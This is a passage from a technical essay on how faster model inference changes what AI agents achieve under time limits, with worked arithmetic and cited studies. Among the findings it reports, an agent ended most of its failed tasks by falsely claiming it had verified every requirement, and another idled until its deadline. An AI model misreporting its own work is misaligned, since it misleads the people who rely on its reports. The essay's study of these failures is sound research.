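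Network and server overhead belongs in e, and it is easy to overlook while the model is slow. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes an example from Codex. Earlier models generated about 65 tokens per second. When OpenAI prepared a model that would generate about 1,000, the time its servers spent checking and preparing each request became a bottleneck. The servers had been reprocessing the full conversation for every request. Keeping a connection open and storing the earlier results made agent loops up to 40% faster from end to end.

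A made-up step shows the scale of the problem. At 65 tokens per second, 650 tokens take 10 seconds, and one second of overhead is 9% of the total. At 1,000 tokens per second, the same text takes 0.65 seconds, and the overhead is now 61%. (The new model was not the old one run faster, so this was not a fixed policy, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Start-up time has a different effect. If it counts against the window, it leaves less time for steps at any speed. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that preparing the agent and its isolated computing environment took 31% to 48% of the total time for tasks that lasted 5 to 11 minutes. With 20 minutes of preparation, the agent in the main example would complete 24 steps instead of 36, and doubling its speed would bring it to 34. The proportional gain is still 43%, but that is 10 extra steps instead of 15.

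Running tools in parallel raises the ceiling on steps. Suppose the 40 seconds of tool time are four separate 10-second tests. If the harness runs them simultaneously, e falls to 10 seconds and the agent completes 51 steps, the same number as if the model's speed had doubled instead. Doubling the model's speed as well increases the total to 90 steps, and the ceiling rises to 360.

A harness can also start a likely tool call while the model is still writing. If the two overlapped perfectly, a step would take only as long as the slower of them. The example agent would then complete 60 steps at its original speed and reach its ceiling of 90 at a speedup of only 1.5. Real systems gain less because they have to guess the call in advance. *TomasuLLM*, which uses this method, reports average speedups of 1.07 on tasks where tools took less than 15% of the time and 1.60 where they took more than 40%.

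### Speedups that keep the outputs and speedups that change them

Whether a faster model still behaves as the slower one would have depends on how the provider achieves the speed.

A faster chip runs the same calculation sooner, and so does a server that processes fewer requests at once. Speculative decoding changes the calculation, but in its exact form it leaves the probability of every token unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the rule for this. Let q(x) be the probability that the draft model proposes token x, and p(x) the probability that the large model would choose it. The system accepts the proposal with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects the proposal, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), so the replacement is always a token that the draft model proposes too rarely.

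For example, suppose the large model would write "test" with probability 0.6 and "edit" with probability 0.4, while the draft model proposes them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The system accepts "test" three times out of four, which gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. It always accepts "edit", which gives 0.2. In the remaining 0.2 of cases, it rejects "test" and writes "edit" instead, which raises the total for "edit" to 0.4. Both words therefore end up with the large model's probabilities. A worse draft model causes more rejections and so saves less time, but it doesn't make the text worse.

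This proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) compared a system of this type with the original model on 1,190 prompts, with both always picking the most probable token. Only 45% of the outputs matched token for token in a common 16-bit number format, but all of them matched in a 32-bit format. The mismatches caused no systematic loss on the tasks tested.

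The way tokens are processed can also affect the output in ordinary serving, without a draft model. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) found that on one setup, processing the last few tokens of a text together instead of one at a time could change which token ranked highest. One different token can change the rest of an agent's run, so two runs of the same policy may differ. But there is little reason to expect the faster runs to be worse on average.

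However, a system labeled "speculative decoding" may change the large model's output. *SpecPilot* (2026) warns that if the large model checks the draft at low numerical precision, tokens can change even where one token was clearly the most probable. Part of the speedup then comes from running a slightly different model.

Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which changes the model itself. The damage can be hard to see on short tests. Kim cites a 3-bit version of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that scored within a point of the 16-bit original on a mathematics competition, yet solved only 63% as many long software tasks. Versions with about 4 bits stayed much closer to the original. Kim's own method, which tunes the compression on text that the model wrote during agent sessions, matched the original at 3 and 2.5 bits. So the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether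 a quantized agent is as capable as the original.

A quantized agent may waste more steps even when its final score does not drop. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) describes an agent whose score stayed flat when its weights went from 16 bits to 4, while the share of its tool calls naming a nonexistent tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allowed ten failed calls per episode, enough to absorb the extra errors. To make as many calls to real tools as before, the quantized agent would need about 30% more calls in total. In the one-hour example, doubling the speed allows 43% more steps, so most of the added steps would go toward making up for the errors.

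At very low precision, the speedup can be a bad trade. Kim's 2-bit version generates 26% more tokens per second than the 3-bit version, which lets the example agent take 41 steps instead of 36. But on the long software tasks, it solved 33, while the 3-bit version solved 47.

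## Whether the agent uses the time it saves

The number of steps that fit into a time window is only an upper limit on how many an agent takes. Whether the agent uses the time saved by a speedup for extra work depends on what ends the run and whether the agent takes the clock into account.

### What ends the run

The table applies six stopping rules to the bug-fixing agent, whose attempts take five minutes at the original speed and three at double speed.

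| What ends the run | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| A cap of 12 attempts | 12 attempts in 60 minutes | 12 attempts in 36 minutes |
| A token cap that the 12th attempt uses up | 12 attempts in 60 minutes | 12 attempts in 36 minutes |
| The agent's claim to be finished, after 6 attempts | 6 attempts in 30 minutes | 6 attempts in 18 minutes |
| A harness that rejects false claims and resumes the run, for up to an hour | up to 12 attempts | up to 20 attempts |
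| A one-hour clock that the agent cannot see | 12 attempts | 20 attempts |
| A one-hour clock that the agent can see | up to 12, depending on its plan | up to 20, depending on its plan |

*Engagement Process* (2026) describes a model, trained without regard to a token cap, that answered 78.6% of test problems correctly but only 28.4% both correctly and within 1,000 tokens. A faster chip would not bring any of the overlong answers under that cap, but it could bring some of them under a limit set in seconds.

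According to *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a step in the dominant agent frameworks ends when the agent reports that it has finished. Such reports are often wrong. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), one agent ended 35 of its 45 failed terminal tasks by claiming that it had verified every requirement. Faster execution doesn't help in these cases, because the agent treats the task as complete and doesn't use the time saved.

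Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a loop with a separate check that the agent cannot alter and a budget fixed in advance. The harness sends the agent back to work that fails the check. A faster agent has room for more repairs if the budget is one hour, but not if it is three attempts, which is another step cap. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) records a run in which a reviewer confirmed that a program failed to clean up after a cancellation, but time ran out before the agent completed a repair that a faster model might have finished.

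The check also has to be sound, or the run will end early regardless of execution speed. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their own catalogue that could pass when the work they were supposed to examine was missing.

Many runs have more than one stopping rule, and a speedup can change which one applies. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has an hour and a cap of 15 attempts. At the original speed, it runs out of time after 12 attempts. At double speed, it reaches the cap at minute 45, and any further speedup only makes it finish earlier.

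### A clock that only cuts the run off

The simplest time limit affects the agent only by ending the run. Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Learning How to Cube*. They trained a small language model to help with satisfiability problems, in which a solver has to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or prove that none exist. The model picks a variable and splits the problem into two smaller ones, one where the variable is true and one where it is false. A conventional solver then has five seconds to solve each piece. If it fails, the model splits that piece again. The time limit for the whole problem is 30 minutes.

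This limit stops a run but never affects its decisions, so cutting a recorded run short at minute ten gives the same result as a ten-minute limit. Erata and colleagues could therefore get the results for every shorter limit from the same 30-minute runs. Out of 100 problems, their model solved an average of 38.2 within 5 minutes, 42.0 within 10, 43.0 within 15, 44.2 within 20 and 47.4 within 30. The strongest hand-written splitting rule solved slightly fewer within 5 minutes, 37.0, but more within 30, 51.6. Each series is a performance profile, and the two profiles cross between 10 and 15 minutes.

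The same kind of log can show what a faster model would have done. If only the model speeds up, the run takes the same course, but each event happens earlier by the generation time saved up to that point. The trained model spent 9.4% of its time choosing splits, so even if it chose instantly, it would need about 27 minutes to get as far as it did in 30. The untrained model spent 39.5% of its time choosing splits, so it would need about 18 minutes to match its own 30-minute run. These times are calculated from the paper's averages, not reported in the paper. The logs don't show what the untrained model would do with the other 12 minutes, because they end where the slower run ended.

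The five-second limit inside the loop, by contrast, does affect decisions. If the whole machine ran faster, the conventional solver would finish some pieces that previously needed another split, so the run would proceed differently. Coding agents often have similar internal limits, such as a maximum time for each command.

### A clock the agent can see

When the agent can tell the time, a recorded run no longer reliably predicts a shorter or faster one. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract in four to six minutes. Every agent learned the total time at the start, but only some received the remaining time with every message. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest on both sides, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. The same model could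 clearly negotiate, since it reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when the limit was on the number of messages instead.

A repeated reminder to act with urgency worked even better than the countdown, although it didn't mention any times, so the countdown did more than tell the agents how much time was left. Telling the agents to keep track of time themselves raised the deal rate of GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7%, but GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with that instruction than without it.

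In most of these negotiations, each message also used up time as if it were spoken at 150 words per minute, a delay that a faster server would not shorten. Sehgal and colleagues repeated the experiment without this delay and with shorter time limits. Agents without a countdown made a deal 1% of the time in 30 seconds and 83% of the time in 60, while agents with a countdown made one 84% of the time in 30 seconds. Most of the remaining delay presumably came from the model, so running it twice as fast might have helped the agents without a countdown about as much as showing them one. This comparison is rough because the agents knew their time limit, which would still have been 30 seconds with a faster model.

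A countdown does little to help some models unless they also run faster. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning for each message and sent only about 2.5 messages per negotiation. It made a deal in 1.0% of cases without the countdown and 3.3% with it.

### How models respond to longer limits

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on longer tasks. Its 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, speeding up a database and training a small language model, have time limits of 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0 represents the solution the agent starts with, and 100 represents an estimate of the best attainable result. The agents never see the cases that determine their final score, and they have no pass mark to use as a stopping point.

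Six models attempted each task four times at each of seven shortened time limits, doubling from 1/128 to 1/2 of the full limit. The results at the full limit come from eight attempts. Only the limit and the time stated in the instructions changed.

| Model | Share of limit used | Runs cut off, from 1/128 to 1/2 of the limit | Score at 1/128 | Score at 1/8 | Score at 1/2 | Score at full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
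| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82–88% | 27% to 0% | 2.9 | 22.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60–75% | 1% to 0% | 2.3 | 14.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95–106% | 90% to 14% | 8.1 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95–106% | 75% to 5% | 6.7 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 41.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 74–103% | 62% to 1% | 0.4 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56–94% | 21% to 0% | 1.1 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 12.4 |

(Shares above 100% occur because the harness checks the limit only between turns.)

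Every model scored higher with each doubling of the time limit. The last doubling added 11.1 points for Fable 5.2, 10.0 for Opus, 5.6 for Astra and 4.0 for Sol. The 95% interval for Sol runs from 0.3 to 7.6, so its gain could be very small. The two GPT models scored highest at the shortest limits and gained about 5 points with each doubling, while the two Claude models gained more as the limits grew. Fable 5.2 matched Astra at a quarter of the full limit and scored 10 points higher at the full limit.

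Opus ended nearly all of its runs itself, after 60% to 75% of whatever time it had, but its score still rose from 2.3 to 41.6. It read its deadline in the first step or two and planned around it. In one run, it stopped with about 23 minutes left because it judged that this was not enough time for another change and a full validation.

Cole and colleagues tested this directly by changing the time limit on single tasks. When Opus had eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Yet most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours (38 of 48 for aircraft design and 40 of 48 for storm surges). Estimating the four-hour aircraft score by cutting off the eight-hour runs at four hours would therefore have given a much higher score than Opus achieved when it was told it had only four hours.

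Raising the time limit on the aircraft task to sixteen hours added another 10.8 points, and the average working time rose from 2.5 hours to 8.9. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for 1.57 hours on the same task with an eight-hour limit and 1.61 hours with a sixteen-hour limit, and its score was practically the same.

A visible time limit doesn't always change the agent's work so much. On two other tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging the functions in a program, Cole and colleagues compared the results of half-length runs with snapshots taken halfway through full-length runs. The difference was 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval that included zero. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that on some tasks, truncating a longer run can fairly approximate a run with a shorter limit, even when the agent knows its deadline.

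### From more time to more speed

Cole and colleagues varied the time limits but not the models' speed, so the effect of a speedup has to be inferred. An agent that works for 75% of an eight-hour limit should still work for about six hours at double speed. It would fit more steps into those hours, and so gain from the speedup even though it never reached the limit. An agent that stops after a certain amount of work, as GLM-5.3 seems to do on the aircraft task, would do the same work and finish earlier. The share of runs that reach the deadline is therefore a poor measure of how many could benefit from a speedup.

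Doubling the model's speed should also add less than doubling the time limit, because the tools don't speed up. At the shorter limits, the typical Claude run spent 32% to 73% of its time in model calls, which would allow about 1.2 to 1.6 times as many steps at double speed. For the GPT models the share was 93% to 99%, which suggests almost twice as many steps. That estimate is probably too high, because Astra and Sol often kept working while long jobs ran in the background, and a faster model would run out of other work sooner and have to wait for them.

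Limits other than time can also keep an agent from using the time it saves. Each aircraft run allowed twelve test flights, and a faster model would get no more. At time limits of four and eight hours, Opus used all twelve and typically submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes after the last one, often with hours to spare. It considered further changes hard to validate without more flights.

On five tasks, Opus and Sol did better with one full-length run than with two half-length runs. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average than the half-length run they submitted, which was the one that scored better on the cases they could see. Even if they had always picked the better half-length run, they would have scored 3.4 points lower than with the full-length run. For these models, this favors speeding up a single agent over adding a second copy at the old speed.

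### How well agents judge their own running time

An agent that plans by the clock needs some idea of how long its work takes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *AgentTime* on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, with Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra running in Codex. They removed the benchmarks' own time limits and asked each agent to work on a task for a set time, such as a full 5 or 20 minutes. Each task had three requested times, the longest usually 16 times the shortest. The agent received the requested time only as an instruction, and a hidden cutoff ended the run at twice the task's longest requested time.

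Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Fable usually ran over on the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12.1 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 1.9 times. Swapping harnesses changed these responses much less than swapping models did.

The requested time barely affected how much work Fable 5.1 did, while Fable 5.2 used a steady share of every limit in the engineering tasks. The difference between versions may explain part of this, but the kind of task probably matters too. Fable 5.1 responded much more strongly to the requested time on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. For those tasks, the slope that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report implies about 8.5 times as much work when the requested time is 16 times as long,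 compared with about 1.6 times as much on the rest. A speedup should likewise bring more extra work on open-ended tasks than on questions that the agent treats as settled.

An agent can also fill its time without deliberating. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 agentic runs that Astra had finished on time. In 11 of them, it was still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24 it was re-checking earlier work, which counts as deliberation. In the other 14 it had apparently finished and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. If Astra ran faster, it might spend the time it saved sleeping.

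On most tasks (62% to 64%, depending on the agent), the score was the same at the longest time request as at the shortest. It was higher on 23% to 25% of tasks. Some gains were large. On one computer-use task, the score rose from 36% with a 15-minute request to 100% with a 60-minute one.

The agents also tended to overestimate how long they would need. When no duration was requested, Sol took a median of 6 minutes per task but forecast 15. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.8, compared with 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable. Overestimating could waste a speedup, because an agent that expects the next attempt to take ten minutes will stop with eight minutes left, even if a faster server would have let it finish in four.

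Agents can correct such errors if they can see how long earlier steps took. When asked afterward how long a run had lasted, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 if its transcript contained timestamps and other clues. Without them, the factor rose to 5.38, mostly because of errors on short questions. A harness that hides the time may therefore keep an agent from noticing that it has become faster. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave to future work whether an agent would estimate time better with much faster inference or if it knew its own generation speed.

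### Training a model to use its time

Ma and colleagues tried to teach a model this skill. They measured how long each model took to answer a question without a time limit, then gave it 0.75, 1, 2 or 3 times as long. The ordinary Qwen models wrote only slightly more when they had more time, and often failed to finish when they had less.

Their training method, Timely-RL, starts with examples of solutions that fit various time limits. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A late answer earns nothing. A wrong answer given on time earns a small fixed reward, and a correct one earns a larger reward plus a bonus that grows with the share of the time used. The bonus is proportional to sin(πt/2T), where t is the time taken and T is the limit, so a correct answer that takes half the available time gets 71% of the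 maximum bonus.

During training, the coefficient on generation time described earlier simulates faster and slower devices. At 0.5, for example, ten seconds of generation are reported to the model as five. The model therefore has to respond to the reported time rather than rely on a fixed number of tokens per second.

The table shows the results at 0.75 times the original answering time. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions.

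| Model | AIME: on time / correct | GPQA-Diamond: on time / correct | MATH: on time / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% / 26.7% | 36.0% / 20.0% | 48.0% / 42.0% |
| The same model after Timely-RL | 53.3% / 33.3% | 52.0% / 36.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% / 33.3% | 43.4% / 33.3% | 75.0% / 74.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% / 30.0% | 48.0% / 44.0% | 34.0% / 34.0% |

Much of the improvement in punctuality came from training on the examples, which alone brought the on-time rates to 46.7%, 48.0% and 56.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards, without time limits, reduced the rates to 33.3%, 46.0% and 48.0%. Evidently, a model can become less punctual if later training doesn't reward finishing on time.

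These tests varied the time limit rather than the speed, but on questions that involve almost no tool time, the two changes have nearly the same effect. Doubling the speed under a limit of 0.75 times the original answering time is like raising the limit to 1.5 times. Qwen3-8B would finish more of its answers, but further speedups would then help little because it barely lengthens its reasoning when it has more time. The model trained with Timely-RL does lengthen its reasoning as the limit grows, so it could use the same speedup to reason more.

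## What the extra steps are worth

A faster agent can take more steps without thinking any harder. Suppose it has to convert a hundred files to a new format, one file per step, following a fixed plan. At the pace of the agent in the earlier example, it converts 36 files in an hour, or 51 at double speed. The owner gets 15 more files converted, but the extra steps only carry out the plan.

Rising token use is ambiguous in the same way. An agent may use more tokens because it puts more effort into a task of a given size, or because the task is larger. Only the extra effort amounts to a larger reasoning budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, draws a related distinction in *More compute, more capability* between tokens that execute the steps of a task and tokens that support reasoning, planning and checking. The institute also found that the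 number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. No model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Many of those tokens are presumably needed to carry out such a long attack, however well the agent plans it.

But faster execution also leaves more of the window for deliberation. Suppose the routine part of a job takes 24 steps. At the original speed, the agent has 36 steps and can spend 12 of them choosing and checking. At double speed, it has 51 and can spend 27 that way. The total number of steps has risen by about 40%, while the number left for deliberation has more than doubled. Converting a hundred files leaves no steps for deliberation at either speed. So the objection is right about jobs that fill the window, but for shorter jobs the increase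 in total steps understates how much more the agent can deliberate.

What that room is worth depends on whether the agent starts over, revises what it has, or takes one line of work further.

### Retries with a reliable test

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that a verifier, such as a complete set of tests, always recognizes success. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the agent succeeds with probability

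1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose an attempt takes 12 minutes and the model spends 60% of that time generating. One hour allows five attempts. Doubling the model's speed shortens an attempt to 8.4 minutes, which allows seven. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the probability that at least one succeeds rises from 0.67 to 0.79. An infinitely fast model would still need 4.8 minutes of tool time per attempt, so it would get twelve attempts and succeed with probability 0.93.

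The two extra attempts help most on tasks that the agent solves occasionally. They raise the chance of at least one success by at most 12 percentage points, when p is about 0.15. They add 2 points at p = 0.01 and almost nothing at p = 0.8, where the first five attempts are already nearly certain to include a success.

The gain shrinks further if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.4 and the agent can never solve the other half. A first attempt still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but doubling the speed raises the success rate only from 0.46 to 0.49, and no speedup can raise it above 0.50. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible. After five failures that probability is 0.93, so a sixth attempt has about a 3% chance of success, compared with 20% if every task had p = 0.2.

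Real tasks look more like the mixed case. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. Based on the measured success rates for individual problems, ten tries would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Some agent tasks also remain unsolved even at 32 times the usual time limit.

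*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many problems can fall much more slowly, as a power law, if enough of them have success rates near zero. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) write the average failure rate after k attempts as proportional to k^(−α), with α commonly below 1. If α is 0.5, the agent needs four times as many attempts to halve its failures, and going from five attempts to seven removes about 15% of failures, compared with 36% when every task has p = 0.2.

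When one deadline covers many tasks, the agent can avoid part of this loss by moving on to other tasks. Meir and colleagues propose trying each task once, then returning to the unsolved ones. They prove that no other way of distributing independent attempts solves more tasks on average. In the mixed example, the agent would use its extra attempts on untried tasks with a 20% chance of success before returning to tasks with a 3% chance.

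### Retries without a reliable test

Real tests sometimes pass wrong answers and fail right ones. Let τ be the probability that a test accepts a correct attempt and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Iyengar derives the probability of submitting a correct answer:

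(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that some attempt passes, and a/s is the chance that a passing attempt is right. The formula also covers an agent that submits the first attempt to pass. With p = 0.2 and a test that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, doubling the speed in the one-hour example raises success from 0.54 to 0.61. More attempts cannot raise success above 0.69. The test rejects most wrong attempts, but they are four times as common as right ones, so many of the attempts that pass are still wrong.

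Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew attention to this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They also considered cases where submitting a wrong answer does harm, such as when a user installs faulty code. In those cases, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because a long series of failures makes it more likely that the first attempt to pass is a false positive. A faster agent in that position should sometimes give up before using its whole window.

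If no test exists, the agent can take a vote among its attempts. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, so extra votes cannot fix a mistake the model makes most of the time. In the data Iyengar analyzes, majority voting by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH levels off near 43%, although with enough attempts at least one answer is right for 98% of the problems.

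Shared errors also make each additional vote worth less. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that n votes with correlation γ are as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, measured by how much the vote share varies. At a correlation of 0.1, the formula makes five votes worth 3.6 independent votes, seven worth 4.4, and a thousand worth about ten.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Repeated attempts by one model probably share even more errors.

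Developers can also use voting to choose each action in a run. A speedup alone would not add votes, because the policy sets the number per step, but it could leave time for more. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had a model propose several actions at each step and take the most common one. On one set of website tasks, ten proposals per step raised success from 38.8% to 43.2%, and twenty brought no further gain. On a set with longer tasks, success fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with twenty, probably because votes for the same action were split between different wordings.

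On the longer tasks, asking the model to reason about the proposals worked better than voting. With five proposals, the success rates were 27.4% and 20.2%. But the model sometimes overruled a correct consensus, so Lee and colleagues used this extra call only when the votes disagreed, since extra deliberation is most likely to help when the decision is still open.

### Self-critique

Agents also use extra steps to check and revise their own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well this works for ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. They identified the first point in each run where the agent had a complete solution, recreated that state in a fresh environment and ran the official tests, so they could compare the agent's own verdict with the test results.

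The agents checked their work in over 99% of these runs. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they detected, so they fixed roughly three in ten wrong solutions. When an agent reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, but when it found none, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

The work after the first complete solution raised accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points, and by at least 14 for every agent. If the deadline arrives just after the first complete solution, a modest speedup could therefore raise accuracy considerably, though it would not help an agent that had wrongly approved its own solution.

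Some answers are much easier for a model to check than others. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models revised their answers without outside feedback. On satisfiability problems, where a model can check a solution by substituting it into the formula, revision removed an average of 66% of the errors and rarely spoiled a correct answer. On hard reasoning and knowledge questions, the gains were smaller, and in the worst case revision turned 13% of all answers from right to wrong.

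If each round corrects a share r of the wrong answers and makes a share b of the right ones wrong, accuracy approaches r/(r + b) as rounds are added. On the satisfiability problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 73% of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 76% to 94%. A second round at the same rates would raise it to about 98%. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, the model corrected 20% of its wrong answers but made 38% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%, and more rounds at those rates would leave it near 34%.

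The rates may also get worse as the rounds continue. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that over repeated rounds, models flag more of their wrong answers but leave fewer of the right ones alone. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images and then went through five rounds of checking and revision. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. When the check approved a wrong answer, that approval became part of the feedback for later rounds and helped the error persist.

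*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) points out that a loop that keeps rewriting one solution can damage a valid one. Separate retries carry less of this risk because they leave earlier attempts intact. A harness can also save each version of a rewritten solution, but it then needs a reliable way to tell which is best.

### One longer run

In many projects, the agent learns from each result what to do next, so extra steps extend a single investigation rather than adding separate attempts or reviews. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests judgments about scientific ideas. Raising the limit from 15 messages to 50 improved most models' performance because they could gather and check more evidence.

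Some of the information an agent needs comes only from experiments. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write tasks of a suitable difficulty for another model. With 45 minutes, the agent Kimi K3 scored between 0.06 and 0.31 on three groups of tasks. With 180 minutes, the group with the lowest score improved the most. The paper attributes the improvement to better control of difficulty. An agent has to run the other model on a draft, see how often that model succeeds, and adjust the draft, because it cannot work out the difficulty by reasoning. Those trial runs count as environment time, which a faster agent would not shorten.

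Agents that run out of time do not always make the best use of it. On the chip-layout tasks in *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GLM-5.3 Flash reached the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra finished small circuits early and put more effort into larger ones. It averaged a score of 0.75 using 11 million tokens per task, while the larger GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 using 34 million. A speedup would give GLM-5.3 Flash more steps in many of its runs, but if it performs like the larger model, each step would be worth much less than one of Astra's.

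A better rule for allocating a budget can improve results more than a bigger budget. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that explores several lines of research and gives each a value V. It chooses which line to continue with probability proportional to V^(1/r), where r is the share of the budget left. At the start, a line with a value of 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one with 0.4. When a quarter of the budget is left, it is sixteen times as likely. Because models tend to overrate their own work, the search measures how much each step added instead of how good the result is. On questions that required several searches, it outperformed independent parallel runs with four times the budget.

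### When more time helps and when it does not

Wiedmann and colleagues tested how the value of time depends on the rest of the agent. In each of four tasks, a coding agent had to find and operate a published scientific model. Three of the tasks were to estimate the redshift of galaxies (a measure related to their distance) from images, to recognize promoters (the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts), and to predict how RNA molecules fold. The fourth was to answer astronomy questions, on which the specialist model did worse than the agent's own model.

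The experiments varied how much information the agent received, whether it wrote out and kept its reasoning, how firmly the prompt told it to verify its answer, the size of the Qwen model, and the time window (5, 10 or 20 minutes). Each of the 432 configurations was run five times on each task, for 8,640 runs in total. On the first three tasks, a score of 0 means the agent did no better than the language model alone, and 1 means it matched the specialist.

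The table shows how the average score on those tasks changed when the window grew from 5 minutes to 20. The last column includes only configurations that finished at least one run at every window length.

| Group of runs | Change, all finished runs | Change, matched configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | −0.067 | −0.045 |
| Middle model | −0.030 | −0.021 |
| Largest model | +0.025 | +0.036 |
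| No extra information | −0.002 | +0.004 |
| Name of the right specialist | +0.004 | +0.020 |
| Name and instructions for running it | +0.045 | +0.045 |
| Full recipe for the task | −0.006 | −0.006 |

Extra time raised scores when the agent had the largest model or instructions for running the specialist, but still had something to work out. It didn't help an agent with the full recipe, which could do the job in 5 minutes, or one with too little information to make use of the other 15.

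The decline for the smallest model is less certain than it looks, because part of it was a selection effect. A longer window lets more runs finish, and some of the later runs have poor answers that lower the average. When Wiedmann and colleagues required at least three finished runs at every window length, the decline disappeared (0.81 at 5 minutes and 0.82 at 20).

The galaxy task gives clearer evidence that extra time can make results worse. Its raw score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls below 0 when they are worse than always guessing the average. Without extra information, the score fell from −0.43 to −0.71 as the window grew, and it fell by about as much in the matched configurations. With instructions for running the specialist, it rose from −0.61 to −0.38. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that an agent without the right information may spend the extra time continuing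 with a wrong approach.

The scores behind these averages are noisy. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repetitions of the same configuration, so a single run at each speed would be weak evidence of how much a speedup helps.

The smallest model's faster generation resulted in more, shorter steps. Its median generation time per step was 2.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the largest model. In the 5-minute window, it took a median of 25 steps, while each of the larger models took 18. Quadrupling the window raised these medians only to 36 and 24 because many runs ended before the deadline. The smallest model's additional steps did not improve its scores.

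Wiedmann and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 separately and found that the window affected it more than anything else they varied. But it spent a larger share of its time on tools than any other model they timed, so it had the least to gain from faster generation.

Telling agents to verify their answers had little effect. The share of runs that compared results with reference data rose from 19% with the weakest instruction to 22% with the strictest. About three quarters of runs checked only the format of their answers. Wiedmann and colleagues then gave two models a tool that scored the current answer on request. The share of runs that used reference data roughly tripled, and the average score on the first three tasks rose from 0.822 to 0.923 for the middle Qwen model and from 0.865 to 0.889 for Step-3.7-Flash.

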